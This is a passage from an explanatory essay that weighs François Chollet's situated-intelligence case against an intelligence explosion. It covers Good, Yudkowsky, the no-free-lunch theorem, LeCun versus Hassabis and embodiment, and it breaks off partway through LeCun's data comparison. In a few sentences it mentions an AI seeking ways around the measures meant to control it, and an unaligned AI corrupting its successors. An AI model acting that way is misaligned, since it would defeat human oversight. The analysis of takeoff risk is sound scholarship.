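# Machine learning researchers' situated-intelligence arguments against recursive self-improvement

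## The intelligence explosion and the researchers who doubt it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical event in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build even better ones, with each round of improvement coming faster than the last. The idea dates from the 1960s and underlies much of the worry about AI, because machines could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it before anyone had time to react. A number of machine learning researchers doubt that it will happen. The fullest case against it comes from François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras. Chollet argues that intelligence is situated, meaning that it belongs to a whole system of brain, body, surroundings and culture, all of which limit it. If he is right, an AI that rewrites its own "brain" improves only one part of that system, and the other parts soon limit its progress.

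### From Good's paragraph to the seed AI

The original argument comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the machines that came after them. His reasoning takes up a single paragraph. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has long defended the idea, quotes it at the start of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013).

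Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human being, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argues, such a machine could design better machines than people can. He concludes that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Most of Good's argument follows from the definition, but the explosion doesn't. A machine might design a slightly better successor, and the successor might then need ten times as long to find the next improvement, because the easy ones are gone. To get an explosion, Good needs a further premise about how much design ability each gain in intelligence adds. The philosopher David Chalmers supplied one in 2010, the "proportionality thesis", which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate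 increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) lists it alongside some thirty other attempts to define these ideas. Much of the later dispute is about whether anything like Chalmers's thesis is true.

Chollet points to a second gap in Good's argument. Good compares the machine with one human being, but thousands of people design AI, using computers, textbooks and each other's results. A machine could therefore outthink any individual and still be less capable than the people and tools that together built it.

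Yudkowsky gave the idea a more definite form in 1998 with the term "seed AI". LessWrong's *Seed AI* describes it as a general AI that improves itself by repeatedly rewriting its own source code without human intervention. It might start with very little intelligence and need many rounds to reach or pass the human level. Unlike Good's machine, which starts out more intelligent than humans and builds new machines, a seed AI can start below the human level and works on itself. Chollet argues against a version between the two, in which the first seed AI is slightly better than humans at general problem-solving and then far surpasses them almost at once. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which answers Chollet's essay passage by passage, Yudkowsky accepted this as more or less what the term had meant. He added that he by then preferred to talk about "capability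 gain", meaning how a system's power grows with more resources and more optimisation, and that self-improvement was only one input to it.

### Self-improvement without an explosion

Writers use "recursive self-improvement" to mean quite different things. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses it in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* to mean an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. The company writes that it has not yet reached this point. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) uses the phrase much more broadly, to include cases where humans still do almost all the work, where AI merely multiplies the speed of progress, or where the gains quickly fizzle out.

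In the broad sense, recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which in turn help build still better ones. This sense is better for judging Chollet's argument because it leaves the speed of the process open. An intelligence explosion is the special case in which each round of gains comes faster than the last without needing more people or hardware.

Recursive self-improvement can happen without an intelligence explosion. Suppose AI systems take part in AI research, and the first doubling of their efficiency takes two years. The improved systems are better researchers, but the remaining problems are harder. If the two effects cancel, each later doubling also takes two years. After eight years, efficiency is 16 times higher and AI has helped at every step, but progress has not sped up. If the problems get harder faster than the researchers get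 better, the next doublings take four years, then eight, and recursive self-improvement continues at a slowing rate.

If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, the rounds take two years, one year, six months and so on, and the whole infinite series fits inside four years. Ord takes this case from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who imagined in 1985 that AI might do the work of making computers faster, and so speed up its own work with every doubling. Nobody expects progress to actually become infinite. Ord argues that a round of improvement takes some minimum time, if only because somebody or something has to train the next model. Once the rounds stop getting shorter, the curve cannot reach infinity at a fixed date, though it can still grow faster than an exponential if the gains per round keep growing. Pointing out that nothing grows forever therefore doesn't refute people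 who believe in an explosion, because their case requires only that the acceleration last long enough to matter.

Yudkowsky draws the same contrast with a nuclear pile, where *k* is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. If *k* is below one, the reaction dies away. The first human-made pile to go critical, in Chicago in December 1942, had a *k* of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes, slowly enough for Enrico Fermi to shut it down after 28 minutes. It grew this slowly because a small share of neutrons are emitted late. If the pile had reached the same *k* on prompt neutrons alone, its output would have doubled every tenth of a second. The duration of each turn of the loop can therefore matter as much as the gain from it.

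The matching cases for AI are a "fizzle", a "combustion" and an "explosion". In the fizzle, returns grow only as the logarithm of effort. With base-10 logarithms, 1,000 units of work produce 3 units of improvement. Reinvesting those 3 raises the total to 3.0013, and another round adds less than a millionth of a unit. In the combustion, AI joins the economy as one more kind of skilled labour, and growth shifts gradually to a higher rate. Yudkowsky offers the uranium pile as an illustration and says he is not arguing from analogy, which is sensible because an AI, unlike uranium, might look for ways around the measures meant to control it.

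### The doubters

Researchers who expect something short of an intelligence explosion have different reasons. Chollet, Rodney Brooks, Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell rely on all or part of the situated-intelligence argument. Brooks, a roboticist, built machines on the principle that intelligent behaviour comes from a body acting in the world. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for work on deep learning, argues that human intelligence is specialised and that systems trained on text miss most of what animals learn through their senses. Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, counts the belief that intelligence is all in the brain among the field's recurring mistakes.

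Nathan Lambert and Tim Dettmers don't rely on the situated argument. Lambert, who trains open language models, argues that AI does improve AI, but that friction causes some loss in each round, so he calls the process "lossy self-improvement". Dettmers, known for methods that let large models run on modest hardware, argues that computation happens in physical chips whose gains are running out. Either objection could be right even if the situated argument fails and a brain in a jar could think perfectly well.

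### The situated argument in five steps

Chollet's essay doesn't number its premises. Put in order, from the passages that MIRI quotes, they come to this:

1. Intelligence is always relative to a class of problems. An octopus is good at being an octopus and a human at being human. Chollet appeals here to the no-free-lunch theorem, the result that, averaged over all possible problems, no learning or search method beats any other.
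2. What a mind can do depends on its body, its surroundings and its culture as well as its brain.
3. Those other parts improve slowly, through the work of countless people over long periods.
4. Improving the "brain" alone therefore runs into bottlenecks. A bottleneck is the slowest necessary part of a process, which limits the speed of the whole.
5. So there will be no intelligence explosion.

Chollet illustrates the fourth step with a factory whose owner speeds up the conveyor belt without increasing throughput. In an interview, AI Podcast Clips' *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, he attributes the disagreement to a view of intelligence as a property of the brain alone, like the height of a building. He offers very clever people as a counterexample, because he thinks their brains are not what limits them. In his account, Einstein succeeded because he was a great problem-solver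 who met a great problem at the right time. Many similarly gifted people never meet such a problem, so they have only "potential intelligence".

Someone could accept the first two steps and still expect an intelligence explosion. Even if a mind needs a body, experience, or a culture to learn from, it might not need much of them, and it might get them quickly. Yudkowsky argues that proving *some* experience is necessary doesn't show that the amount is large, or that acquiring it takes three decades rather than three days. He also asks why the argument doesn't rule out humans, since chimpanzees too have bodies, surroundings and one another, and this did not stop a related species from becoming vastly more capable than they are.

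The argument therefore depends mainly on steps three and four, which are claims about rates. For AI research, the relevant "surroundings" are largely computers, code, data and the results of experiments. These may improve as slowly as Chollet thinks culture does, or AI may be able to improve them too. Chollet allows that intelligence can grow through a "co-evolution" of mind, senses and environment, so his argument applies to an AI that upgrades only its own software. To extend it to an AI that also designs its chips and runs its own laboratories, he needs the separate claim that the outside world will still hold it back.

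### What "no explosion" can mean

Three conclusions travel under the same banner, and evidence for one often gets spent on another.

The strongest claim is that AI far beyond human ability is impossible. Chollet's essay doesn't go that far, though it can sound as if it does. MIRI's reply calls the essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", while later citations have "implausibility" in the title. Chollet writes that civilisation may eventually produce artificial brains more intelligent than a single human, and he discusses superhuman AIs that people develop together over centuries. He denies that such an AI could then build something greater than itself.

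A weaker conclusion is that AI far beyond humans is possible but will arrive gradually. This is closer to what Chollet defends, but it doesn't follow from the absence of an explosion, because capabilities can jump while people do all the improving. Yudkowsky gives the example of Go, where machines improved startlingly fast without anything he would call a seed AI. "Gradually" also needs to be quantified. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano defined a "slow takeoff", in a passage that Cunningham reproduces, as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year. Robin Hanson, an economist, put the actual doubling time in 2008 at about 15 years.

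The most modest conclusion is that AI speeds up AI research without the process running away. This is much like one of the futures Anthropic sketches, in which AI does most of the development work, humans still choose directions and judge results, and the gains compound. Chollet is more sceptical. In his essay, he describes civilisation as already improving itself at a roughly linear pace and predicts that better artificial brains won't fundamentally change this. A measured speed-up in AI research would therefore count against his forecast but not against the modest conclusion. To refute the modest conclusion, someone would have to show that rounds of improvement get faster without extra people or hardware.

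Some people also infer that if there is no intelligence explosion, the risk of extinction is low. This inference has some merit, because if improvement is slow, people can notice a dangerous system and correct it before its successor arrives, and no single project is likely to outrun the rest of the world in a week. Anthropic thinks a stall in AI progress is unlikely, but grants that one would give governments and societies the most time to adapt.

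Still, the inference assumes that AI can only destroy us through an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky calls the general mistake "bounded, therefore harmless" and gives the example of a supernova, which is not infinitely hot but which you still can't survive in a fireproof suit. Ord gives more specific reasons to worry about self-improvement that never explodes. It could speed up AI development relative to safety research and to society's ability to understand what is going on. It could also give one unaligned AI, whose aims conflict with ours, the chance to corrupt every system that comes after it. Ruling out an explosion removes the fastest route to catastrophe, but how far this lowers the total risk depends on the slower routes, which the situated argument doesn't address.

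### How common the doubt is

The best recent evidence on what researchers think comes from *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), which draws on interviews with 25 people in August and September 2025. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes each, and the participants included seven researchers at frontier AI companies (those building the most capable models), four who had left such companies, and nine academics.

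Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could achieve recursive self-improvement, but 16 of the 25 transcripts contain scepticism about explosive growth on technical grounds. Participants could accept that AI might improve itself while doubting that this would lead to an explosion. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, so at least some of those who voiced doubts must also have been worried. Others, mostly academics, did not rule out recursive self-improvement but had little concern about the risks, often for the same technical reasons.

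Opinion also split by workplace. Researchers at the frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their own work through steady improvement, while academics more often saw major obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. One professor, however, saw no obstacle to automating what a PhD student does. Participants said that people inside the companies had watched earlier objections fail one after another, but also that the companies attract believers and need to impress investors. They said academics work in a culture that rewards criticism, and one said that raising the subject there risks a reputation as a crackpot.

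These interviews cannot serve as a poll. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 took part. They found seven participants by searching the literature for phrases such as "intelligence explosion", eight through conference workshops on related subjects, and ten through recommendations and professional contacts, including some from a training programme in AI safety. This recruitment probably favoured people who already took the idea seriously. One author devised the themes and applied them to the transcripts, with no second coder to check the work, and the team used Claude to sort participants into the categories in their charts. The interviews are also more than a year old, and the field changes quickly.

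The reasons for doubt are perhaps more informative than the counts. Eleven participants raised computing power as a limit and five raised data. Fifteen distinguished carrying out research from coming up with ideas or judging them, and often expected the ideas to be the harder part. Field and colleagues do not list bodies, senses or culture among the constraints.

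## Whether there is such a thing as general intelligence

Chollet first argues that intelligence is always relative to a class of problems, and he concludes that there is no such thing as "general" intelligence. In the passages that MIRI quotes, he supports this partly by observing that the AIs of 2017 did narrow jobs such as playing Go or sorting images into 10,000 known categories. He adds that we know "for a fact" from the no-free-lunch theorem that general intelligence does not exist. If he is right, an AI can only get better at some particular class of problems, rather than more intelligent in general.

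### What the theorem proves

The theorem comes from Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. It concerns search, such as looking for the lowest point in a landscape or the shortest route through a list of cities. A problem is a function *f* that gives every candidate in a finite set a value from a finite list. A search algorithm *a* picks the next candidate to check, using only the candidates it has already checked and their values, and repeat visits don't count. After *m* checks it has an ordered list of values, *d*. Wolpert and Macready proved that for any two algorithms a₁ and a₂,

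Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂),

where each sum runs over every possible problem *f*, and P(d | f, m, a) is the probability of getting the list *d* from *m* checks on problem *f* with algorithm *a*.

If every possible problem counts equally, a given list of results is equally likely whichever algorithm is used. Any score that depends only on the list therefore has the same average for every algorithm, so an algorithm that scores above that average on some problems must score below it on others. Algorithms that always move uphill, always move downhill, or pick candidates at random are equally good, on average, at finding the highest point.

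Wolpert had proved a similar result for learning from examples in 1996. For problems with two possible answers, it means that every learner, averaged over all such problems, is right on 50 per cent of the examples it hasn't seen (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, 2023).

This version is small enough to check by hand. Suppose the task is to guess the third bit of a three-bit sequence from the first two. There are eight such sequences, and each possible opening pair (00, 01, 10 or 11) begins two of them, one ending in 0 and the other in 1. Whatever the guess after a given pair, it is right for one sequence and wrong for the other. A rule picks one of two guesses for each of the four pairs, so there are 16 possible rules, and each is right for exactly four of the eight sequences.

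Now suppose that regular sequences turn up more often. Let the two constant sequences (000 and 111) and the two alternating ones (010 and 101) each have a probability of 3/16, and the other four a probability of 1/16 each. Some rules now do better than others:

| Rule for the third bit | Right on | Score if all sequences are equally likely | Score if regular sequences are three times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
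| Always 0 | 000, 010, 100, 110 | 50% | 50% |
| Same as the second bit | 000, 011, 100, 111 | 50% | 50% |
| Same as the first bit | 000, 010, 101, 111 | 50% | 75% |
| Opposite of the first bit | 001, 011, 100, 110 | 50% | 25% |

Copying the first bit is now right three times out of four, and it works for two kinds of regularity, constant sequences and alternating ones. The theorem is still true, but it assumes that all eight sequences are equally common.

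Wolpert and Macready grant that no practitioner faces a flat distribution of problems. If P(f) is the probability that *f* is the problem at hand, the chance that algorithm *a* gets the results *d* after *m* evaluations is the sum of P(d | f, m, a) × P(f) over all problems. An algorithm does well overall when it gets good results on the problems most likely to come up, and they call such an algorithm "aligned" with the problems. Years of research on the travelling salesman problem, for example, have produced algorithms that suit the versions researchers care about.

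Igel and Toussaint (2004), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*, state that all algorithms perform equally well on average over a finite set of equally weighted problems if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that shuffling a problem's values among its candidate solutions always produces another problem in the set. A set of smooth landscapes fails this condition because shuffling the heights of a smooth hill produces a jumble.

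However, Wolpert and Macready also warn that the mere existence of structure doesn't justify choosing one algorithm over another, which helps Chollet's case. Someone has to know what the structure is, and the algorithm has to reflect it. In the three-bit example, if the extra weight had gone to 001, 011, 100 and 110, copying the first bit would have been right only a quarter of the time, even though the mix would have been just as uneven. Averaged over all the ways of distributing the weight, the 16 rules tie again. Anyone who believes in a broad problem-solver therefore needs to explain which regularities the real world has.

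### Ranking predictors by breadth

In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky argues at length that, in the real world, sequences that a simple process could have generated are more likely than others. After a million heads in a row, for example, another head is more likely than a tail. Someone who gave every sequence of coin flips the same weight would still predict 50–50 on the next flip after seeing a thousand heads.

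He ranks four predictors by the range of regularities they can handle. The narrowest always gives heads a 73 per cent chance, which is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias but poor for most others.

Laplace's rule of succession is broader. It starts by treating every possible bias of the coin as equally likely. After M heads and N tails, it sets the chance of heads on the next flip at

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

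The estimated probability of heads is 1/2 before any flips, 5/6 after four straight heads, and 151/227, or about 67 per cent, after 150 heads and 75 tails. If the coin's true bias is 73 per cent, the rule's estimate probably gets to around three quarters within a dozen flips and very close to 73 per cent within a couple of hundred. The rule would also work for a bias of 7 per cent. With a fair coin, where there is nothing to learn, the estimate soon settles near 50 per cent, and the rule loses little along the way.

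Laplace's rule ignores the order of the flips, though. If heads and tails alternate perfectly, its estimated probability of heads stays close to 1/2 forever, and if the pattern is heads, tails, tails, repeating, the estimate settles on 1/3. A human spots either pattern and is soon almost certain of every flip.

Solomonoff induction ranks highest. This idealised method, which no real computer could run, considers every program that could have generated the sequence. It gives each program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, so a program ten bits shorter than another starts with 1,024 times the weight. With enough data, it can learn any sequence that a short program can generate.

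On this ranking, humans are specialists only in the sense that they need a world with regularities. Yudkowsky points out that people can work on the Moon, though evolution never prepared them for it, because induction still works there and electrons have the same charge. Neither humans nor anything else would succeed in a universe where the future had no compact relation to the past, but an AI only has to work in ours.

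The ranking is informal, and a broader predictor need not do better at every task. A person watching a biased coin would probably estimate how often it lands heads less accurately than Laplace's formula does. Solomonoff induction also assumes unlimited time and memory, so putting it at the top doesn't show that anyone can build something much broader than a human. The ranking does show that "more general" has a clear enough meaning, even though no predictor is best in every possible world.

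Goldblum and colleagues have tested whether real data are regular in the way Yudkowsky assumes. They use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. A random string of *n* bits has at most a 2^(1−k) chance of being produced by a program at least *k* bits shorter than itself, so the chance of saving 21 bits or more is at most about one in a million. The team used trained neural networks to compress the labels of image collections and of many tables of data, and most of these sets of labels shrank far more than random labels would.

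They also took tables used to predict outcomes such as clicks and airline delays, rearranged the rows as images, and fed them to networks designed for vision. The tables had no spatial structure, but the networks still learned them well enough for the team to prove guarantees about the networks' accuracy on new examples. The researchers answer Wolpert and Macready's demand by arguing that the shared structure is simplicity, and that a flexible model biased toward simple solutions can exploit it in many fields.

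One weakness of this evidence is that people chose the data sets, and we may collect data only where we already expect patterns that suit us. The evidence also mostly concerns one design trained separately on each task, rather than one trained system that can do them all. Still, Chollet's observation that AIs are narrow now holds up poorly. Goldblum and colleagues note that a few designs, above all the transformer used in today's language models, increasingly handle tasks that once each needed specialised software.

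The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was harsher about the theorem, describing it in a December 2017 blog post, *Quickies*, as the trivial statement that nothing outperforms brute-force search on random instances of a problem. He called it "not a promising sign" that Chollet drew conclusions about AI from it. He found some valuable critiques in Chollet's essay, but wrote that it came nowhere near computer science's standard for proving the impossibility claimed in its title. He thought Chollet's certainty was as unwarranted as the futurist Ray Kurzweil's near-certainty on the other side.

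Aaronson is right about the theorem, but Chollet gives it only a sentence and then argues from observation. Chollet's claim that actual minds are specialised could still be true without mathematical support, and other researchers have since defended it.

### LeCun against Hassabis

Yann LeCun revived the dispute in December 2025, when he said on a podcast that the concept of general intelligence is "complete BS". He argued that we seem general to ourselves because we can apprehend only the problems we can think of. *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?* (Sullivan, 2025) quotes him as saying that "there's a lot of problems that we cannot imagine". In an earlier talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said more mildly that the term "artificial general intelligence" is a misnomer because human intelligence is "quite specialized".

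Yann LeCun argues that general intelligence does not exist, and his favourite example is chess. He says people are bad at it because they lack the memory to explore the tree of possible moves, and that machines beat them easily. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports this argument and the reply from Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, who wrote on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence.

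Hassabis conceded that in practice, as the no-free-lunch theorem implies, any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it is learning. But he argued that brains are general in the same sense as a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. He holds that the human brain and the large AI models are both approximately Turing machines, so their design lets them learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. As for chess, he found it amazing that brains which evolved for hunting and gathering could invent the game at all, along with science and the 747.

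Part of this disagreement is about what "general" means. The Hans India's *Can AI Ever Match Humans?* reports that Elon Musk sided with Hassabis and that LeCun then said he objects to using "general" to mean "human level". Sullivan notes a common reply to LeCun, that humans can be generalists without being the best at every task.

The underlying disagreement is about whether ability in principle counts as general intelligence. In the position paper *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, LeCun and three co-authors (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) reply that even if brains are approximately Turing machines, people have finite memory, time and attention, and so can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems". This is a fair answer to Hassabis. Some very simple devices are also universal if they have unlimited time and memory, so that kind of universality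 can't explain why people achieve so much more than those devices.

The "tiny sliver", however, is a share of all possible problems, weighted equally as in the theorem. With two input bits there were 16 rules. With ten there are 1,024 input patterns and 2^1,024 rules, a number with 309 digits, and no mind could represent more than a vanishingly small share of them. But nearly all of those rules are patternless lists of answers that nobody will ever need, so a system could miss almost all of them and still handle most of the problems that matter. Goldfeder and colleagues seem to accept this, since their own goal for AI excludes tasks that have no use.

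They call this goal "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", an AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to perform useful tasks that humans can't. They measure it by how quickly it learns new skills, which is close to Chollet's definition of intelligence, but they reject his view that progress should be measured against human intelligence.

Their case for specialisation rests mainly on limited resources. An AI that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. Training one network on tasks that compete for its capacity can also make it worse at them, which is called negative transfer. They cite AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts protein structures, and argue that an AI that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry is unlikely to match a protein specialist at proteins. In an interview in *Daedalus*, LeCun (2026) similarly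 said that the models that work well for proteins are "really specialized", though he mentioned the hope that more generic ones will come.

The energy argument is sound for infinitely many tasks but much weaker for a few thousand related ones. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure. AlphaFold shows how much a targeted design could achieve, but not that a much larger general system must fall short. Goldfeder and colleagues also allow an important exception, which is that a broad system can keep up with the specialist if it specialises internally, for example by routing protein questions to a part devoted to proteins. Such a system would still be a generalist to its users.

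### From generality to self-improvement

An AI could be far broader than a human even though no finite system is universal, every learner depends on some fit with its world, and humans have large gaps in their abilities. One system can fall much further short of universality than another. Goldfeder and colleagues' chess example supports their opponents. They argue that Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest player ever, is good only by human standards. If so, the best human performance at a task can be far below what is possible.

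An intelligence explosion may not require much generality, so someone could accept Goldfeder and colleagues' whole case for specialisation and still expect one. Good's argument uses only his machine's ability to design machines. A system that excelled at AI research but was poor at unrelated tasks would be enough. In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky observes that natural selection didn't specialise humans for building AI, whereas an AI might be specialised for programming. And since humans can do AI research, an AI that met Goldfeder and colleagues' definition could learn to do it better than humans do.

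The theorem also applies to people, so if it were a barrier to AI improving itself, it would be a barrier to human researchers improving AI too. Averaged over all possible problems, they would do no better than chance. They have nevertheless improved AI for decades, because the problems they face have structure that they can learn.

In *On the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (2017), the computer scientist Boaz Barak agreed with parts of Chollet's essay, but not with its title. He expected that an algorithm would soon have an IQ of 300, or whatever the maximum is, but doubted that this would mean much, since intelligence alone rarely explains why some people change history. He did think that simulating a large population of average humans at high speed would accelerate science. His reply doesn't discuss the theorem or need any notion of general intelligence.

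Barak also disagrees with Chollet's view that scientific progress has been linear. He thinks it has been speeding up because scientists use their results to get more results. For example, computer simulations help physicists, and quantum physics helps engineers build new computers. Barak doesn't measure the acceleration, so these examples can't settle the disagreement, but they do show how better tools could create a feedback loop, whether or not any single mind involved has general intelligence.

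Chollet's premise would count against self-improvement only if he added a claim about how improvement works. He could argue that skill at designing AI doesn't carry over from one generation to the next, because each new system poses a different kind of design problem. Wolpert and Macready's second theorem covers problems that change during the search, and it shows that algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all the ways a problem could change. But AI research doesn't change in arbitrary ways, and the transformer's spread from field to field suggests that good design ideas carry over rather well.

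He could instead argue that every improvement in a system's ability to design AI makes it worse at something else the work requires, such as judging whether an experiment can be trusted. Negative transfer is a mild version of this. For negative transfer to stop self-improvement, it would have to get worse as systems grow, and routing would have to fail to fix it.

The paper *Don't Fear the Reaper* uses a Bayesian model of a reasoning agent to argue that self-modification alone can improve the agent's predictions only so far. It concludes that people worried about AI should pay more attention to who collects and keeps data. If the argument is correct, the limit applies to a perfectly general agent as much as to a narrow one, so the argument doesn't depend on whether general intelligence exists.

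Good's argument omits a premise about how much design ability each gain in intelligence adds, and this premise does not depend on how general the intelligence is. Yudkowsky calls this the "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and considers it the key issue. If returns were low and falling, self-improvement would soon slow even for an AI far more general than any human, while high enough returns could let a narrow specialist in AI design set off an intelligence explosion.

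## Bodies and senses as limits on a mind

Chollet's next premise is that what a mind can do depends on its body and senses as well as its brain. Cognitive scientists call this embodiment, the view that the ways a creature can perceive and act shape how it thinks. If that is true of AI, a system that rewrites its own software will soon need a better body too, and bodies take time to build and to learn to use.

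People claim either that a mind needs a body to become intelligent at all, or that it needs one to gain particular skills, such as picking up a cup. The claim about skills is easy to believe, but lacking such skills would limit self-improvement only if AI research required them. The claim about intelligence is harder to support, but if true, it would be a much more serious obstacle.

### Office robots and a brain in an octopus

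In the 1980s, robots typically built an internal model of their surroundings and used it to plan before they moved. Rodney Brooks built robots without such a model. Each robot ran many simple control processes side by side, and every process connected what the robot sensed directly to what it did. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) reports that robots of this kind operated without supervision in ordinary offices. Brooks argues that such a machine has no central mind with senses at its edges, because "everything is both central and peripheral". The robots show that useful behaviour can come from a body reacting to the world, but since none of them did anything like mathematics, they don't show that abstract thought needs a body.

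Chollet imagines a newborn human brain in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the ocean. In the passages that MIRI quotes, he asks whether the brain would learn to use its eight-legged body, or even survive for more than a few days. He thinks a human brain has built-in expectations of hands that grab, a mouth that sucks and eyes on a moving head. He argues that it could not begin to control a body that didn't match them.

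Yudkowsky replies that built-in expectations might be fixed or adjustable. The part of the brain that controls movement could be like a rule that gives heads a 73 per cent chance however the coin lands. Or it could be like Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates a coin's bias from past flips, starting with 72 heads and 26 tails already counted. This rule also gives heads a 73 per cent chance at first. But if the coin really lands heads 7 per cent of the time, the estimate falls to about 13 per cent after a thousand flips and below 8 per cent after ten thousand, so the wrong expectations delay learning but don't prevent it.

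Yudkowsky doesn't claim to know which description fits the human brain, and doubts that it matters much. People at a console could probably learn to steer an octopus-like robot, as they learn to drive cars and fly planes, because they would use their full ability to learn, not only the part that evolved to move limbs. They could also use Keras, Chollet's own software, to train a program that controls the arms. He considers training such a program the closest match to what a seed AI would do.

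However, the people at the console grew up in human bodies. The example shows that an intelligent mind can learn to control an unfamiliar body, even from a distance, but not that a mind could have become intelligent without a body.

Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, cites evidence that the brain's systems for thinking are closely linked to its systems for sensing and moving. Many abstract concepts also seem to rest on physical ones, as when we talk about grasping an idea. She compares today's neural networks to a brain in a vat because they take in data passively and never act on the world with a body. In her view, human intelligence is a tightly connected whole that includes emotions, desires and common sense, and it isn't at all clear that anyone could separate the parts.

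This is good evidence about people, but people have always had bodies. Yudkowsky points out that evolution tends to produce genes that rely on whatever is always present in a species' surroundings. Human vision, for example, doesn't develop well without light in childhood. He thinks that if a tenth of our ancestors' children had grown up in total darkness, we would probably have evolved a way around this, such as a retina that sends the brain simple made-up shapes to practise on. We may depend on bodies for a similar reason.

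*Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report that summarises a talk by Mitchell, argues that it would be too hasty to treat the body's role in intelligence as a quirk of human design, since any general intelligence might need something like it. Studying humans can't settle this, because there are no humans without bodies to compare. Language models are a better test because they don't have bodies.

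### Moravec's paradox

Computers have long been good at tasks people find hard but bad at ones people find easy, a pattern now known as Moravec's paradox. In a 1988 passage that Mitchell quotes, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old.

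Hans Moravec argues that the parts of the brain that see and move encode a billion years of experience, so seeing and moving feel effortless. He calls deliberate reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and says it works only because this older knowledge supports it. Mitchell concludes that researchers underestimate how hard AI is because they don't notice most of what their own minds do.

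*On logic and generative AI* (2024) also quotes the rest of Moravec's passage, which is less helpful to the sceptics. Moravec adds that abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, that we have not yet mastered it, and that it is "not all that intrinsically difficult". If so, machines could overtake us at abstract work, which includes most AI research, long before they can clear a table. The paradox is therefore a reason to expect automated AI research early, even if good household robots come late.

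Two lectures by Yann LeCun offer a rough check on this. In *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), a talk at Harvard, he listed reasoning, planning, mathematics and the use of tools such as calculators among the things language models were not good at. In *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), a talk at Brown University, he asked why AI can write code, pass the bar exam and win at the International Mathematical Olympiad but can't clear the dinner table. In both talks he said that no robot could clear the table and that there was no Level 5 car, one that can drive itself anywhere, even though 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours.

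In those two years, systems without bodies had gone from doing mathematics poorly to winning at olympiads, and later in 2026 they settled famous open problems. The physical items on LeCun's list had not changed. His lists are not measurements, and he has a reason to stress what language models can't do, since his company, AMI Labs, is building an alternative. They also omit partial successes, such as driverless taxis that carry passengers in limited areas of some cities. Still, the pattern fits the view that a mind needs physical experience to gain physical skills, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that a mind needs a body to be intelligent at all.

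LeCun could answer that these systems have collected skills without becoming very intelligent, because he defines intelligence as fast adaptation to new situations. Someone who accepts that definition can keep the larger claim, but a system could then lack "intelligence" and still do research that improves AI. The claim would therefore have little bearing on self-improvement.

### What reaches a child's eyes

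Language models don't escape bodies entirely, because they learn from text by people who had them. LeCun thinks text is too thin a source. He compares the amount used to train a language model with the data that reach a child's eyes in the first four years, and his figures have changed considerably:

| | March 2024 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training text, in tokens (words or parts of words) | 10 trillion | 30 trillion |
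| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 |
| Total text | 20 trillion bytes | 90 trillion bytes |
| Child's waking hours by age four | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Optic nerve fibres, both eyes | 2 million | 2 million |
| Bytes per fibre per second | 10 | 1 |
| Total visual data | 1,100 trillion bytes | 110 trillion bytes |
| Visual data compared with text | about 50 times as much | about 1.2 times as much |

The newer total for the child comes from

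16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million fibres × 1 byte ≈ 1.15 × 10^14 bytes,

which LeCun gives as 1.1 × 10^14. By his estimate, a person reading nine hours a day would need 400,000 years to get through the text.

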